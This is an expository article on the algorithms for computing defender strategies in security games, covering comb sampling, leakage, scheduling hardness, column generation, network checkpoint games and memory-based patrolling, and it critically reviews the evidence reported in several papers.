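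When an additive game is not zero-sum, the known methods are slower. In *Additive Security Games*, Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) looked for Nash equilibria, which suit an attacker who can't observe the defence. In an equilibrium, the attacker strikes each target always, sometimes or never, and the defender covers it always, sometimes or never, which sorts the targets into nine groups. They proved that only seven types of equilibrium are possible. Their algorithm tries each type with every possible size for three of the groups, so its running time grows as n³. If guards give full protection, only five types remain and the time grows as n².

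With a million targets and a computer that does a billion steps a second, n² steps take about 17 minutes, while n³ steps take about 32 years. Clanin and Bhattacharya describe a 2011 algorithm by Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr that needs only n² time even when guards don't give full protection. It starts with no defensive resources and adds them gradually, recalculating both sides' best responses as it goes. Clanin and Bhattacharya consider their own method far more intuitive, but the older one is better for a very large game.

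If the attacker can make several strikes and observes the defence, a Nash strategy may not be the defender's best strategy unless the game is zero-sum.

### Turning coverage into daily assignments

The defender still has to turn the coverage vector into a daily choice of m targets, and general methods for this can take far longer than finding the vector. Clanin and Bhattacharya cite one whose running time grows as n⁴·⁵, or 10²⁷ steps for a million targets.

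Comb sampling, which Jason Tsai and colleagues introduced in 2010, needs only one pass through the targets. The defender lays the targets end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its coverage, so that the whole line has length m. The defender then draws a random number h between 0 and 1 and assigns guards to the targets at the m points h, h + 1, h + 2 and so on, which are spaced like the teeth of a comb. No target gets two guards, because the points are one unit apart and no target is longer than one unit. The chance that a target gets a guard equals its length, and therefore its coverage.

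*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives a zero-sum example with four targets and two guards. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if the target is guarded and −2 if it isn't. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The best coverage vector is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0 at every target. On the line, target 1 runs from 0 to 2/3, target 2 from 2/3 to 4/3, target 3 from 4/3 to 5/3, and target 4 from 5/3 to 2.

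| Random number h | First tooth lands on | Second tooth lands on | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | target 1 | target 2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | target 1 | target 3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 to 1 | target 2 | target 4 | 1/3 |

Target 1 has a guard in the first two cases, so its coverage is 2/3, and the other three targets also get their intended coverage. The defender can produce each day's assignment by drawing h, without writing out the full mixed strategy.

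Xu and colleagues point out that comb sampling is easy to exploit if part of the day's assignment leaks, because it never uses more than n + 1 different assignments. For example, an attacker might drive past target 1 in the morning to see whether a guard is there. Under the assignments in the table, a guard at target 1 means that target 4 is empty, so the attacker strikes target 4 and the defender loses 1. If there is no guard, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender loses 2. On average the defender loses 4/3, compared with 0 if nothing leaks.

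Comb sampling gives the right coverage whatever the order of the targets, so Xu and colleagues propose shuffling the targets before each draw. This spreads the probability over many more assignments, so seeing whether one target is covered reveals less about the others. The table shows how the defender fares in the four-target game when the attacker can always see target 1.

| Method | Coverage vector | Defender's expected payoff |
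|---|---|---|
| Comb sampling, fixed order | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.33 |
| Comb sampling, new random order each day | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.00 |
| Best mixture with the same coverage | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −0.89 |
| Best mixture with any coverage | (1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9) | −0.33 |

The last method keeps a guard at target 1 every day, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there, but it also gives up the coverage vector that the threshold produced. Once part of the assignment can leak, the payoffs depend on the chance that two targets have guards on the same day, so the targets can no longer be treated separately. Xu and colleagues proved that a key step in computing the best strategy is then NP-hard, even in a zero-sum game with identical resources. If only a few known targets can leak, the step is manageable, though the work doubles with each additional target that can leak.

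The experiments used random games with 20 targets and 10 resources. The best strategy lost about half as much to the leak as ordinary comb sampling, but it took about three minutes per game to compute, compared with seconds for the other methods. When any target could leak, comb sampling in random order did almost as well as the best strategy. The best strategy's advantage was clearer when only five of the targets could leak.

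Xu and colleagues also tested a method that spreads the probability over assignments as evenly as the coverage vector allows. It performed almost identically to random-order comb sampling, but it scales much worse because it fills in a table with about one entry for each pair of a target and a guard. With a million targets and 10,000 guards, that is 10 billion entries, or 80 gigabytes. Shuffling a million targets for comb sampling takes a fraction of a second.

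## What if one resource covers several targets at once?

An air marshal who flies to London and back protects two flights with one trip. A set of targets that one resource covers together is called a schedule. Schedules let a small force protect more targets, but the targets in a schedule cannot be covered independently, so the threshold method can produce coverage that no assignment of guards can achieve.

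Take the game with values 10, 6 and 2 again, and suppose that the one guard works either schedule {1, 2} or schedule {2, 3} each day. The guard can never cover targets 1 and 3 on the same day, so their coverages can't add up to more than 1. The threshold formula can violate this limit if we count the guard as two ordinary guards because it covers two targets a day. The formula then gives coverages of (0.870, 0.783, 0.348), which would hold the attacker to 1.30, but the coverages of targets 1 and 3 add up to 1.22.

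The best feasible policy is to run schedule {1, 2} five days in six and {2, 3} on the sixth. The coverages are (0.833, 1, 0.167), and an attack on either target 1 or target 3 has an expected payoff of 1.67 for the attacker. Both schedules include target 2, so it is guarded every day, which is more than it needs.

### Schedule probabilities that don't fit together

Giving the program one unknown per schedule instead of one per target fixes this for a single guard but can fail for several. With one guard, any list of schedule probabilities that adds up to 1 is a valid mixed strategy.

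Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, give an example with six targets, three interchangeable resources and six schedules of two targets each. The schedules form two triangles: AB, BC and CA in one, and DE, EF and FD in the other. If each schedule has probability 0.5, the probabilities add up to 3, the number of resources. Each target is on two schedules, so it appears to have coverage of 1. But covering all six targets takes three schedules that don't overlap, and any two schedules from the same triangle share a target. Since there are only two triangles, at least one target is always uncovered. If all six targets are worth 1, the program's solution gives the attacker an expected gain of 0, while the true value of the game is 1/6.

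ERASER-C, the fast program for air marshals in the 2009 experiments, also calculates schedule probabilities, so there is no general guarantee that the marshals can carry out its result.

Korzhyk and colleagues worked out which versions of the game can be solved in polynomial time. The second column of the table covers round trips, where each schedule pairs an outbound flight with an inbound one.

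| | One target per schedule | Two targets, one from each of two groups | Any two targets | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable resources** | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| **Different kinds of resource** | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The problems marked NP-hard remain so even in zero-sum games. Air marshals have to return to their home airports, so marshals based in different cities can't fly the same trips. Their scheduling problem therefore belongs in the second row, and it is NP-hard even when every trip is a two-flight round trip.

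The hardness proof for schedules of three targets uses the exact-cover problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide, given a collection of items and a list of triples, whether some of the triples cover every item exactly once. In the corresponding security game, each item is a target, each triple is a schedule, and the defender has one resource for every three items. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target has a guard and 0 otherwise. The defender can guarantee a payoff of 1 only by covering every target every day, which is possible only if some of the triples cover all the items without overlap. An algorithm that solved all such games quickly would therefore solve exact cover quickly too.

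### The search inside the game

Xu traced the difficulty to the problem of finding the pure strategy that covers the greatest total weight when each target is assigned a weight. For a given set of pure strategies, Xu proved that this problem can be solved in polynomial time if and only if the game can, whether the goal is a zero-sum solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, or the defender's best or worst Nash equilibrium.

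The weight of target t is the probability that the attacker strikes it times the amount by which a guard there would improve the defender's payoff. The heaviest pure strategy is then the defender's best reply, and repeated best replies can solve the game. The less obvious half of Xu's theorem is that no method can avoid the search for the heaviest strategy, because an algorithm that solved the games quickly could also be used to do that search quickly.

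| Type of defence | What the search amounts to | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any guard can go to any one target | Take the m largest weights | Easy |
| Each guard suits only some targets | Match guards to targets | Polynomial |
| Air marshals on multi-flight trips | Choose trips that cover the most weight | NP-hard |
| Passenger screening with shared machines | Pack passengers into limited capacity | NP-hard |

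The theorem covers all possible payoffs for a given set of pure strategies, so a particular game may still be easy. It also ignores polynomial factors, so two algorithms can be equivalent in Xu's sense even if one takes n times as long as the other, which is a million times as long with a million targets.

### Column generation

The full program for a game with schedules has one unknown per assignment, where an assignment gives every resource its schedule for the day. The list of assignments is far too long to write out, but an optimal mixed strategy never needs more than n + 1 of them. Column generation looks for those few without listing the rest. (Each unknown is a column in the solver's table, hence the name.) In a zero-sum game it works as follows:

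1. Solve the restricted program, which is the usual linear program limited to a short list of assignments.
2. Read off the prices. The dual variable on each target's row is the probability that the attacker strikes there, and multiplying it by what a guard would save gives the target's price.
3. Search all possible assignments, on the list or not, for the one that covers the highest total price.
4. If that total beats the total for the assignments in use, add the new assignment to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

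When the search finds no assignment that improves on the current mix against the attacker's current probabilities, neither side can gain by changing. The solution is therefore optimal for the full game.

To illustrate the method with the small game, suppose the guard can also work a third schedule, {1, 3}, and the list starts with only {1, 2}.

| Round | Schedules on the list | Probabilities | Attacker's payoff | Prices of targets 1, 2, 3 | Best schedule found | Total price, against those in use |
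|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 1 | 2.00 | 0, 0, 2 | {2, 3} | 2, against 0 |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | 0.833, 0.167 | 1.67 | 1.67, 0, 1.67 | {1, 3} | 3.33, against 1.67 |
| 3 | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | 0.652, 0.130, 0.217 | 1.30 | 1.30, 1.30, 1.30 | none better | 2.61, against 2.61 |

In the first round, the attacker strikes only target 3, so any schedule that includes it works. In the second, targets 1 and 3 matter most, and the search finds the schedule that covers both. The final payoff is 1.30, the same as the threshold formula gave, because the guard can now cover any pair of targets.

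With one guard and three schedules, step 3 is trivial. With 10 marshals and 1,000 trips, it requires searching for the best combination of trips without counting any flight twice, which is the NP-hard problem from the table. When resources are interchangeable and schedules contain two targets, a matching algorithm can do this search in polynomial time. Korzhyk and colleagues use this approach to solve games like the one with two triangles, where the simple program fails. They work with the dual program, so they add constraints instead of unknowns, but the search is the same.

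Column generation avoids listing every assignment, but the restricted program still has one row for each of the n targets. Its list of assignments can also grow long, because a mix generally needs about one assignment for each partly covered target. In the earlier game with a million targets and 10,000 guards, about 138,000 targets are partly covered. If column generation added one assignment at a time, it would need a similar number of rounds, each with a search and a million-row linear program. By the end, the table would hold about 138,000 assignments of 10,000 targets each, or about 1.4 billion nonzero entries, compared with 3 million in the compact form.

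### Branch-and-price

If the game isn't zero-sum, the program also has to identify the target the attacker chooses. One way is to run column generation once for each target, as in the multiple-LP method. Another is branch-and-price, which runs column generation inside branch and bound. The solver still branches on binary unknowns, but it starts each relaxation with a short list of assignments and then searches for more. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues used branch-and-price for their games with a protection budget.

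The computation multiplies because every branch needs its own rounds of column generation and every round needs a search. Weak bounds add more branches.

### Air marshals and airport screening

In 2017, the best exact methods could solve only much smaller problems than the agencies faced. Sinha and colleagues report that ASPEN, a branch-and-price solver from 2010 and the best published one for air marshals, could handle about 200 flights, while an average of 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. The company that managed the air marshals' software told Sinha's team privately that it treated the game as zero-sum to make it manageable, and that a run still took hours.

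Solvers for airport screening also fell short of real problem sizes. The defender assigns passengers to teams of screening tools, such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector, and each tool can check only so many people an hour. The best solver, MGA, could handle up to 110 flights an hour, but 220 can leave Atlanta in that time.

Sinha and colleagues gave up on exact solutions. For air marshals, their method, RAND, has three steps:

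1. Solve the simple program with one unknown for each pairing of a marshal and a trip. The result may be impossible to carry out, but no real strategy can beat its value.
2. Use comb sampling to draw one trip for each marshal, with the probabilities from step 1.
3. If two marshals end up on the same flight, cancel trips until no flight has more than one.

Each draw gives one day's assignment, so the defender never has to write down the full mixed strategy. The loss comes from the cancelled trips.

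The air-marshal tests used 10 marshals and 1,000 trips of five flights each, with 30 random zero-sum games at each size. Plain column generation hit the one-hour limit at 700 flights, while RAND took a few seconds and was up to 1,000 times faster. RAND's solutions were 19 per cent worse than column generation's at 300 flights and 5 per cent worse at 900. With 3,500 flights, RAND finished in under five seconds. In the screening tests, RAND took 10 seconds on games with 110 flights, where MGA reached the one-hour limit, and lost at most 1.5 per cent in solution quality on average. It handled 280 flights in under 25 seconds.

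These results close the gap in size, but the 5 per cent figure may not hold for a real schedule. Sinha and colleagues report losses only for games with up to 900 flights. They also kept the number of trips fixed as they added flights, so the average flight was on about 17 trips in the games with 300 flights and on fewer than two in those with 3,500. Fewer shared flights mean fewer conflicts to repair, which probably explains why the loss shrank. A real timetable with many overlapping trips, or a larger force of marshals, could raise the loss again.

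Sinha and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for air marshals or screening can guarantee a result within even a logarithmic factor of the optimum. With 10 marshals and trips of five flights, the guarantee they proved for RAND allows a result at least 160 times worse than the best. The case for the method therefore rests on its average performance in the experiments.

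### When the attacker also has a long list

So far the attacker has chosen one of n targets, so the restricted program could include every possible attack. In a network security game, the attacker takes a route through a road or computer network, and the defender places checkpoints on the links. The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network. Xu's theorem doesn't cover these games, because the payoff depends on whether any checkpoint lies on the route, not on the coverage of a single target.

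*A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) studied checkpoints in Mumbai, where police began inspecting traffic after the 2008 attacks. An earlier method, RANGER, calculated the probability of a checkpoint on each road and added these probabilities along the attacker's route. The total is too high when one route can pass two checkpoints, because the second adds nothing to the chance of catching an attacker whom the first has already caught.

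In their example, three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, a single road leads on from there to a target worth 2, and the defender has two checkpoints. By RANGER's probabilities, the attacker can expect only 0.4, but no placement of the checkpoints achieves this, and the attacker can actually get at least 0.8. The optimum is 0.44. On the Mumbai maps, RANGER was suboptimal in at least 90 per cent of the tests, and its average error was over 200 when the average target was worth 500.

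The exact alternative is the double oracle method, which grows a list for each player. The version for Mumbai, RUGGED, works like this:

1. Start with a few checkpoint placements and a few routes.
2. Solve the small zero-sum game that consists of only these.
3. Search all placements for the defender's best reply to the attacker's current mix, and add it to the defender's list.
4. Search all routes for the attacker's best reply to the defender's current mix, and add it to the attacker's list.
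5. Stop when neither reply improves on the value of the small game. Otherwise return to step 2.

The two replies also give upper and lower bounds on the value of the full game, so the defender can stop early with a known error. In one test on a 50-node network, RUGGED came within 1 per cent of the largest payoff after 210 rounds and finished after 310.

Both searches are NP-hard, and RUGGED uses a solver to run them as mixed-integer programs. The table shows RUGGED's running times, in seconds, for maps of southern Mumbai on a 2.8 GHz desktop computer.

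| Nodes in the road network | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 23 | 33 |
| 129 | 6.6 | 33 | 486 | 3,140 |
| 252 | 17 | 626 | 2,014 | 34,345 |

The slowest case took nine and a half hours. It had about 10¹⁰ placements and at least 10¹² routes, but these maps had only two to four targets. ORIGAMI took only an hour and a half to solve its game with a million targets, which had vastly more possible assignments. A long list of strategies isn't a problem if a short list of probabilities can replace it. When no such replacement is possible, the number of targets is a weak guide to difficulty. Results for large networks are therefore poor evidence about large numbers of targets, and vice versa.

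Two years later, *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe) extended the method to all of Mumbai, with 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. Its algorithm, SNARES, avoids most of the hard searches by first looking for a better reply, not necessarily the best one. To find one, it places each checkpoint on the street where that checkpoint stops the most remaining danger. SNARES runs the exact search only when this quick search finds no improvement, so it still ends at an optimal solution.

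SNARES also starts with better lists. It finds the smallest set of streets that cuts off the most valuable target and draws the first placements from that set. Good starting lists matter less than one might expect, though, and poorly chosen ones can slow the method down because they are full of strategies it never uses.

### Layered graphs

In *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024), both players move through a graph without seeing each other. The graph has one layer for each time step, and a player's strategy is a path from the first layer to the last. A compact graph can therefore represent a huge number of strategies.

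The difficulty depends on what happens after the defender catches the attacker. If the attacker pays a fine each time and carries on, the expected total is a sum over pairs of links, which can be calculated from the probability of using each link. A linear program whose size is proportional to the graph then solves the game. If the first capture ends the attack, the game is NP-hard, because the payoff depends on the probability that the two paths meet at least once. Adding up the separate probabilities would count some captures twice, as RANGER does.

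For the hard version, Černý and colleagues compared double oracle with a linear program that lists every path. The maps ranged from Lower Manhattan, with 87 nodes, to the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, with 721. The linear program could not solve games of modest size within the six-hour limit. Double oracle could handle games with around 10¹⁰ paths, because the optimal strategies used only a tiny share of them. On the Manhattan map, stopping each search after one second made double oracle up to about three times faster.

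The game's size was a poor guide to running time here too. In a simulation of poaching in a state park, a longer time limit gave both sides more paths but sometimes made the game easier to solve. The extra time let the poacher reach a spot so rich in animals that the poacher almost always went there, which simplified both sides' best strategies.

### Tree-based sampling

Several recent methods replace the exact search with a neural network. A common one is PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which keeps the double oracle loop but trains each reply by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation). These replies are only approximate, and their errors can build up from round to round.

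*Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (Zhuang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) drops the replies altogether. Its method, TSO, builds a route one junction at a time, using a neural network to give the probability of each turn. The probability of the whole route is the product of these, so TSO can sample routes without listing them. It then uses sampled games to adjust both players' networks towards a point where neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

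On a graph with 64 nodes and up to 20,029 routes, TSO came much closer to equilibrium than PSRO. It did about as well as NAL, an earlier method that trains in the same way but has to list every strategy. The largest test had 10,000 nodes, 31,660 roads and routes of up to 100 steps, which was too large for NAL. TSO trained for four days and PSRO for about two weeks. Attackers got past TSO's checkpoint in 68 to 75 per cent of games, and past PSRO's checkpoint or a randomly placed one in about 99 per cent.

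TSO clearly beat PSRO at this size, but Zhuang and colleagues could not measure how far TSO was from equilibrium. TSO's trained attacker succeeded in 75 per cent of games against TSO's defender, while attackers that chose routes at random succeeded in about 72 per cent.

The test was also easier than its size suggests. With only one checkpoint, the attacker can never meet two, so the chance of capture is the sum of the probabilities that the checkpoint is on each road of the route. A linear program can solve this kind of additive game. Even with a layer for each of the 100 steps, the program would have only a few million rows, which current solvers can handle. An exact solution would have shown how close TSO's defender was to optimal. With several checkpoints, the sum no longer gives the chance of capture, but the tests with two defenders used much smaller graphs.

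### Learned filtering

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) narrows the search instead. Its games simulate an attack on a company's computers over 100 time steps, and each device is a target. The paper starts from DOAR, a double oracle method from *CyGym* (2025), which introduced the simulator. Because a player can act on any subset of the devices at each step, DOAR builds up its choice piece by piece, using a neural network to estimate how good each option is, but it still searches over every device.

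The new method, MetaDOAR, adds a small neural network that scores the devices and passes only the highest-scoring ones to DOAR. The number of devices it keeps grows with the logarithm of the total, so in the experiments it kept three of 1,000 devices and four of 10,000. It also stores earlier estimates and reuses them for parts of the device network that haven't changed.

Lanier and Vorobeychik compared MetaDOAR with DOAR and five other learning methods on networks of 10 to 10,000 devices. MetaDOAR had the highest average payoff at every size. With 1,000 devices it scored 0.14 per device, twice DOAR's score. With 10,000 it scored 0.010, against 0.007 for the next best method, but each figure comes from only two runs.

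The higher payoffs are hard to interpret for a defender because the paper describes the game as zero-sum but appears to average the attacker's and defender's payoffs, and in a zero-sum game that average is always zero. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a limit on the damage from filtering, but with their settings the limit is 100 times the most that the filter can lose at a single step, and they don't measure that loss.

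## Why does patrolling over time lead to polynomial programs?

The defender's constraints in a static game are sums of coverage probabilities. In a patrolling game, an attack succeeds only if the patroller stays away from the target for several steps in a row, and the probability of a sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of each move.

### The patrolling game

*A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) sets the patrolling game on a graph of positions joined by links, where only some positions are targets. At each time step, a single patroller moves along one link and checks the position at the other end. As before, the attacker watches the patroller and chooses when to strike, and d is the length of the attack.

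The attacker gains the target's value from a successful attack, incurs a penalty if caught, and gets nothing by staying away. The defender's payoff is the total value of the targets that survive, so catching an attacker is worth no more than deterring one. If the defender also got a bonus for captures, it might do best by leaving a target exposed as bait.

Most work on these games restricts the defender to positional strategies, in which the next move depends only on where the patroller is now. A positional strategy is a table of transition probabilities. The entry xᵢⱼ is the probability that a patroller at i moves to j, and each row adds up to 1.

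### An attack that takes two steps

Suppose there are three equally valuable targets, the patroller can go from any of them to any other or stay put, and an attack takes two steps. The attacker strikes target 2 while the patroller is at target 1. The attack succeeds if the next two moves both avoid target 2, which can happen in four ways: the patroller can go to 1 and then 1, to 1 and then 3, to 3 and then 1, or to 3 and then 3. The probability of missing the attack is therefore

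x₁₁x₁₁ + x₁₁x₁₃ + x₁₃x₃₁ + x₁₃x₃₃

If every transition probability is 1/3, this comes to 4/9, so the patroller catches five attacks in nine.

The attacker can choose any of three targets and strike when the patroller is at any of three positions, so there are nine such expressions. With v as the attacker's best chance of success, the program reads:

- minimise v
- subject to: the probability of missing target t for two steps, starting from i, is at most v, for every t and i
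- and xᵢ₁ + xᵢ₂ + xᵢ₃ = 1 for every i, with no entry below 0

The second line makes this a polynomial program because it multiplies unknowns together. With an attack length of three, each expression has eight terms of three factors. In general, n targets and an attack length of d give (n − 1)ᵈ terms of d factors, so each expression is a polynomial of degree d. With a million targets and an attack length of 10, every constraint would have about 10⁶⁰ terms.

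### Trading long products for short ones

To avoid writing out all those terms, Basilico and colleagues introduce an auxiliary unknown for the probability that a patroller who starts at i is at j after w steps without having visited target t. Each of these unknowns depends on the ones for w − 1 steps.

In the three-target game, let g₁ and g₃ be the probabilities that a patroller who starts at target 1 is at target 1 or target 3 after two steps, without having visited target 2:

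- g₁ = x₁₁x₁₁ + x₁₃x₃₁
- g₃ = x₁₁x₁₃ + x₁₃x₃₃

With an attack length of three, the probability of missing target 2 is then g₁x₁₁ + g₁x₁₃ + g₃x₃₁ + g₃x₃₃. No term has more than two factors, so the program is bilinear. The reduction grows with the attack length. At a length of 10, 36 products of two factors replace 1,024 products of ten.

This adds many unknowns, one for every combination of target, starting position, current position and step. A smaller version works backwards and doesn't need to record where the patroller ends up. It uses the probability of missing t for w steps from i, which is the sum, over every position j except t, of xᵢⱼ times the probability of missing t for w − 1 steps from j. The table gives approximate sizes for both versions when the targets are fully connected and an attack takes 10 steps.

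| Targets | Transition probabilities | Auxiliary unknowns, forwards | Products, forwards | Auxiliary unknowns, backwards | Products, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9 million | 900 million | 90,000 | 9 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 9 billion | 9 trillion | 9 million | 9 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million targets, the transition probabilities take 8 terabytes to store, before counting any of the program's constraints. The static game needed a million coverages, or 8 megabytes. Brázdil and colleagues complain that programs grow in proportion to the number of targets, but this understates the problem for patrolling, where the strategy itself grows with the square of that number.

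These figures are for one patroller in a zero-sum game. With two patrollers, a positional strategy depends on both their positions. A million targets give 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of positions and about 2.5 × 10²³ transition probabilities. If the game is not zero-sum, Basilico and colleagues solve a separate program for each combination of a target and a patroller position that might trigger the attack, as in the multiple-LP method, which makes 10¹² programs. They rejected a single program in the style of DOBSS because it would contain both binary unknowns and products of unknowns, and they knew of no solver that could handle it.

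### Two perfect patrols with a flawed average

Size is only part of the difficulty. A linear program has a convex set of solutions, meaning that the average of any two valid solutions is also valid. A solution that no small change can improve is therefore the best one overall. This isn't generally true of polynomial programs.

Suppose an attack in the three-target game takes three steps. A patroller who cycles through the targets in the order 1, 2, 3 catches every attack, and so does one who cycles in the order 1, 3, 2. Averaging their two tables gives a patroller who moves to either of the other targets with probability 0.5. If the attacker strikes target 1 as this patroller leaves it, the patroller fails to return at the second step half the time, and in half of those cases also fails to return at the third, so one such attack in four succeeds.

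Only those two patrols are perfect, so they are separate peaks with lower ground between them. With n targets and an attack length of n, there is one such peak for every order in which the patroller can visit the targets in a cycle, so ten targets give 362,880 peaks. When the targets differ in value or attack length, the peaks can differ in height. A local solver climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak and stops there, however low that peak is.

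A global solver has to prove that no other solution is better. The standard method replaces each product x × y with a new unknown z and gives z linear limits. If x and y are between 0 and 1, z can't exceed either of them or fall below x + y − 1. These limits are loose. At x = y = 0.5, they allow any z from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. To tighten them, the solver splits the range of x in two and treats each half as a separate problem. This is branch and bound again, except that the range of a probability can be split many times, whereas a binary unknown needs only one split. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of unknowns that appear in products.

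### The sizes that solvers have reached

The 2009 experiments used SNOPT, a local solver for nonlinear programs. The main example had 29 positions, five of them targets, with attack lengths of 8 or 9. Basilico and colleagues first removed positions that are not on a shortest route between targets, because the patroller never needs to visit them. Then they removed attacks that can't be the attacker's best choice. For example, if a patroller at A has to pass through B to reach the target in time, the attacker should strike when the patroller is at A instead of B.

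| Version of the 29-position game | Programs to solve | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 812 | over 48 hours |
| Unneeded positions removed | 240 | 31 hours 21 minutes |
| Poor attacks removed as well | 30 | 29 minutes |
| Both sides rank the targets in the same order | 1 | 48 seconds |

In 2012, Basilico and colleagues tested larger games on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. Without reductions, the program ran out of memory on a closed ring of 44 positions when 20 per cent of them were targets, and on every irregular floor plan, the smallest of which had about 50 positions. With reductions that keep the best positional strategy, the limit for floor plans was 75 positions, 10 per cent of them targets. Coarser reductions, which can make the strategy worse, raised the limit to 166 positions.

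Corridors were much easier to solve. A zero-sum game on a corridor with 200 positions and 100 targets took about six minutes on average, because the reductions left no more than about a dozen attacks to consider. When the patroller has to walk along a line, the best time to attack is when the patroller is at one end. These reductions remove nothing in a fully connected network, because every target is one step from every other, so no position is off the shortest routes and none lies on the way to another.

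Basilico and colleagues also looked for fixed patrols that catch every attack, which doesn't require a polynomial program. Their algorithm builds a route one target at a time and backtracks when it can no longer reach some target in time. On random graphs with 500 targets, it finished within ten minutes in 90 per cent of cases, and those runs took 5.5 seconds on average. But the attack lengths in these tests ranged up to at least 500,000 steps, and a round of 500 single-step moves takes only 500 steps, so most of the deadlines were very loose.

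The 2016 software-protection game by Basilico and colleagues has the same structure. According to Brázdil and colleagues, its strategies are positional and come from standard mathematical programming, which limits the size of game it can handle. With 100 million modules, a modest number for the setting they consider, a positional strategy for a single patroller would have 10¹⁶ entries and take up 80 petabytes.

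### What a patroller without memory gives up

A positional strategy can be much worse than one that depends on where the patroller has been. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) gives an example of a corridor with a target at each end. Walking between the midpoint and either end takes one step, and an attack takes four. The attacker sees which way the patroller turns.

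A patroller without memory doesn't know at the midpoint which end was visited last, so the best option is to toss a fair coin. The attacker waits until the patroller turns right, then strikes the left end. The patroller reaches the right end at step 1 and the midpoint at step 2. Half the time, the patroller then goes left and stops the attack at step 3. Otherwise the patroller goes right again and is only back at the midpoint at step 4, when the attack succeeds. A patroller who remembers the last end visited can alternate between the ends, returning to each every four steps and catching every attack.

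The 2012 experiments are weaker evidence against this than they seem. Positional strategies achieved at least 99 per cent of the best possible payoff in games where a patroller with memory could just barely catch every attack. But the payoff is the total value of the surviving targets, and an attack threatens only one of them, so with 15 equally valuable targets, a defender who never stops an attack still keeps 93 per cent of the total. A score of 99 per cent would then mean that about 15 per cent of attacks succeed.

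Basilico and colleagues also proved that a positional strategy, which uses no memory, always keeps at least half of the total value. Their example with two targets at the ends of a long line comes arbitrarily close to that limit, because a patroller without memory catches almost no attackers there, while one with memory catches them all.

A patroller can gain from knowing the current position even when targets are fully connected, so that any target can be visited next. In the three-target game with an attack length of three, a patroller who ignores the current position does best by choosing uniformly, which catches 70 per cent of attacks, while going round in order catches them all. This is a counterexample to Basilico and colleagues, who argued that knowing the current position doesn't help when targets are fully connected.

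Knowing the current position isn't always enough either. In the same game with an attack length of two, uniform choice catches 55.6 per cent of attacks. In 2015, Brázdil and colleagues found that using different probabilities on odd and even steps catches 61.8 per cent, the best possible. They also studied five fully connected targets, two with an attack length of 2 and three with an attack length of 3. The best strategy catches half of all attacks, and they proved that no strategy based on a fixed number of past positions can match it.

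Giving the patroller memory makes the polynomial program far larger. If the next move depends on the last two positions, each pair of positions needs its own row of transition probabilities. For the 29-position game, if every position were linked to every other, the number of auxiliary unknowns in the forwards version would rise from about 38,000 to about 32 million. At a million fully connected targets, the number of transition probabilities alone would rise from 10¹² to 10¹⁸.

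### Gradient methods

Since 2016, a group at Masaryk University in Brno has developed an alternative that gives the patroller a small memory and doesn't use a general solver. Each position has a few memory states, and the patroller's next position and next memory state depend only on the current ones. The memory can hold anything useful, such as which end of the corridor is next, and doesn't have to record past positions. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2021), in *Regstar*, proved that such strategies can come as close as desired to the best strategy of any kind, given enough memory.

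Their algorithm, also called Regstar, works as follows:

1. Choose random probabilities for all moves between states.
2. Calculate how well the patroller protects each target against an attack at each possible moment, and how a small change in each probability would affect the result.
3. Change the probabilities in the direction that most improves protection against the worst attacks, and rescale them so that they add up to 1.
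4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the improvement becomes negligible.
5. Start again from new random probabilities, and keep the best strategy found.

In step 2, the algorithm works backwards from each target and merges all paths that start in the same state and take the same time, because listing every path would be too slow. This gives the results for every starting point at once.

The random restarts are necessary because the method finds only local optima. In one test, a patroller had to guard ten offices along a corridor, and an attack took 112 time units, exactly long enough for a perfect patrol to exist. Klaška and colleagues ran the algorithm 500 times for each amount of memory. They measured protection on a scale where 100 means catching every attack.

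| Memory states per position | Best protection found | Runs that found a perfect patrol | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (positional) | 34 | 0% | 0.05 s |
| 2 | 50 | 0% | 2.1 s |
| 3 | 55 | 0% | 8.6 s |
| 4 | 100 | 1.2% | 20 s |
| 6 | 100 | 12.2% | 73 s |
| 8 | 100 | 8.6% | 119 s |

With four memory states, almost 99 per cent of the runs stopped at a worse strategy. More memory made success more likely up to a point, but also made each run take longer.

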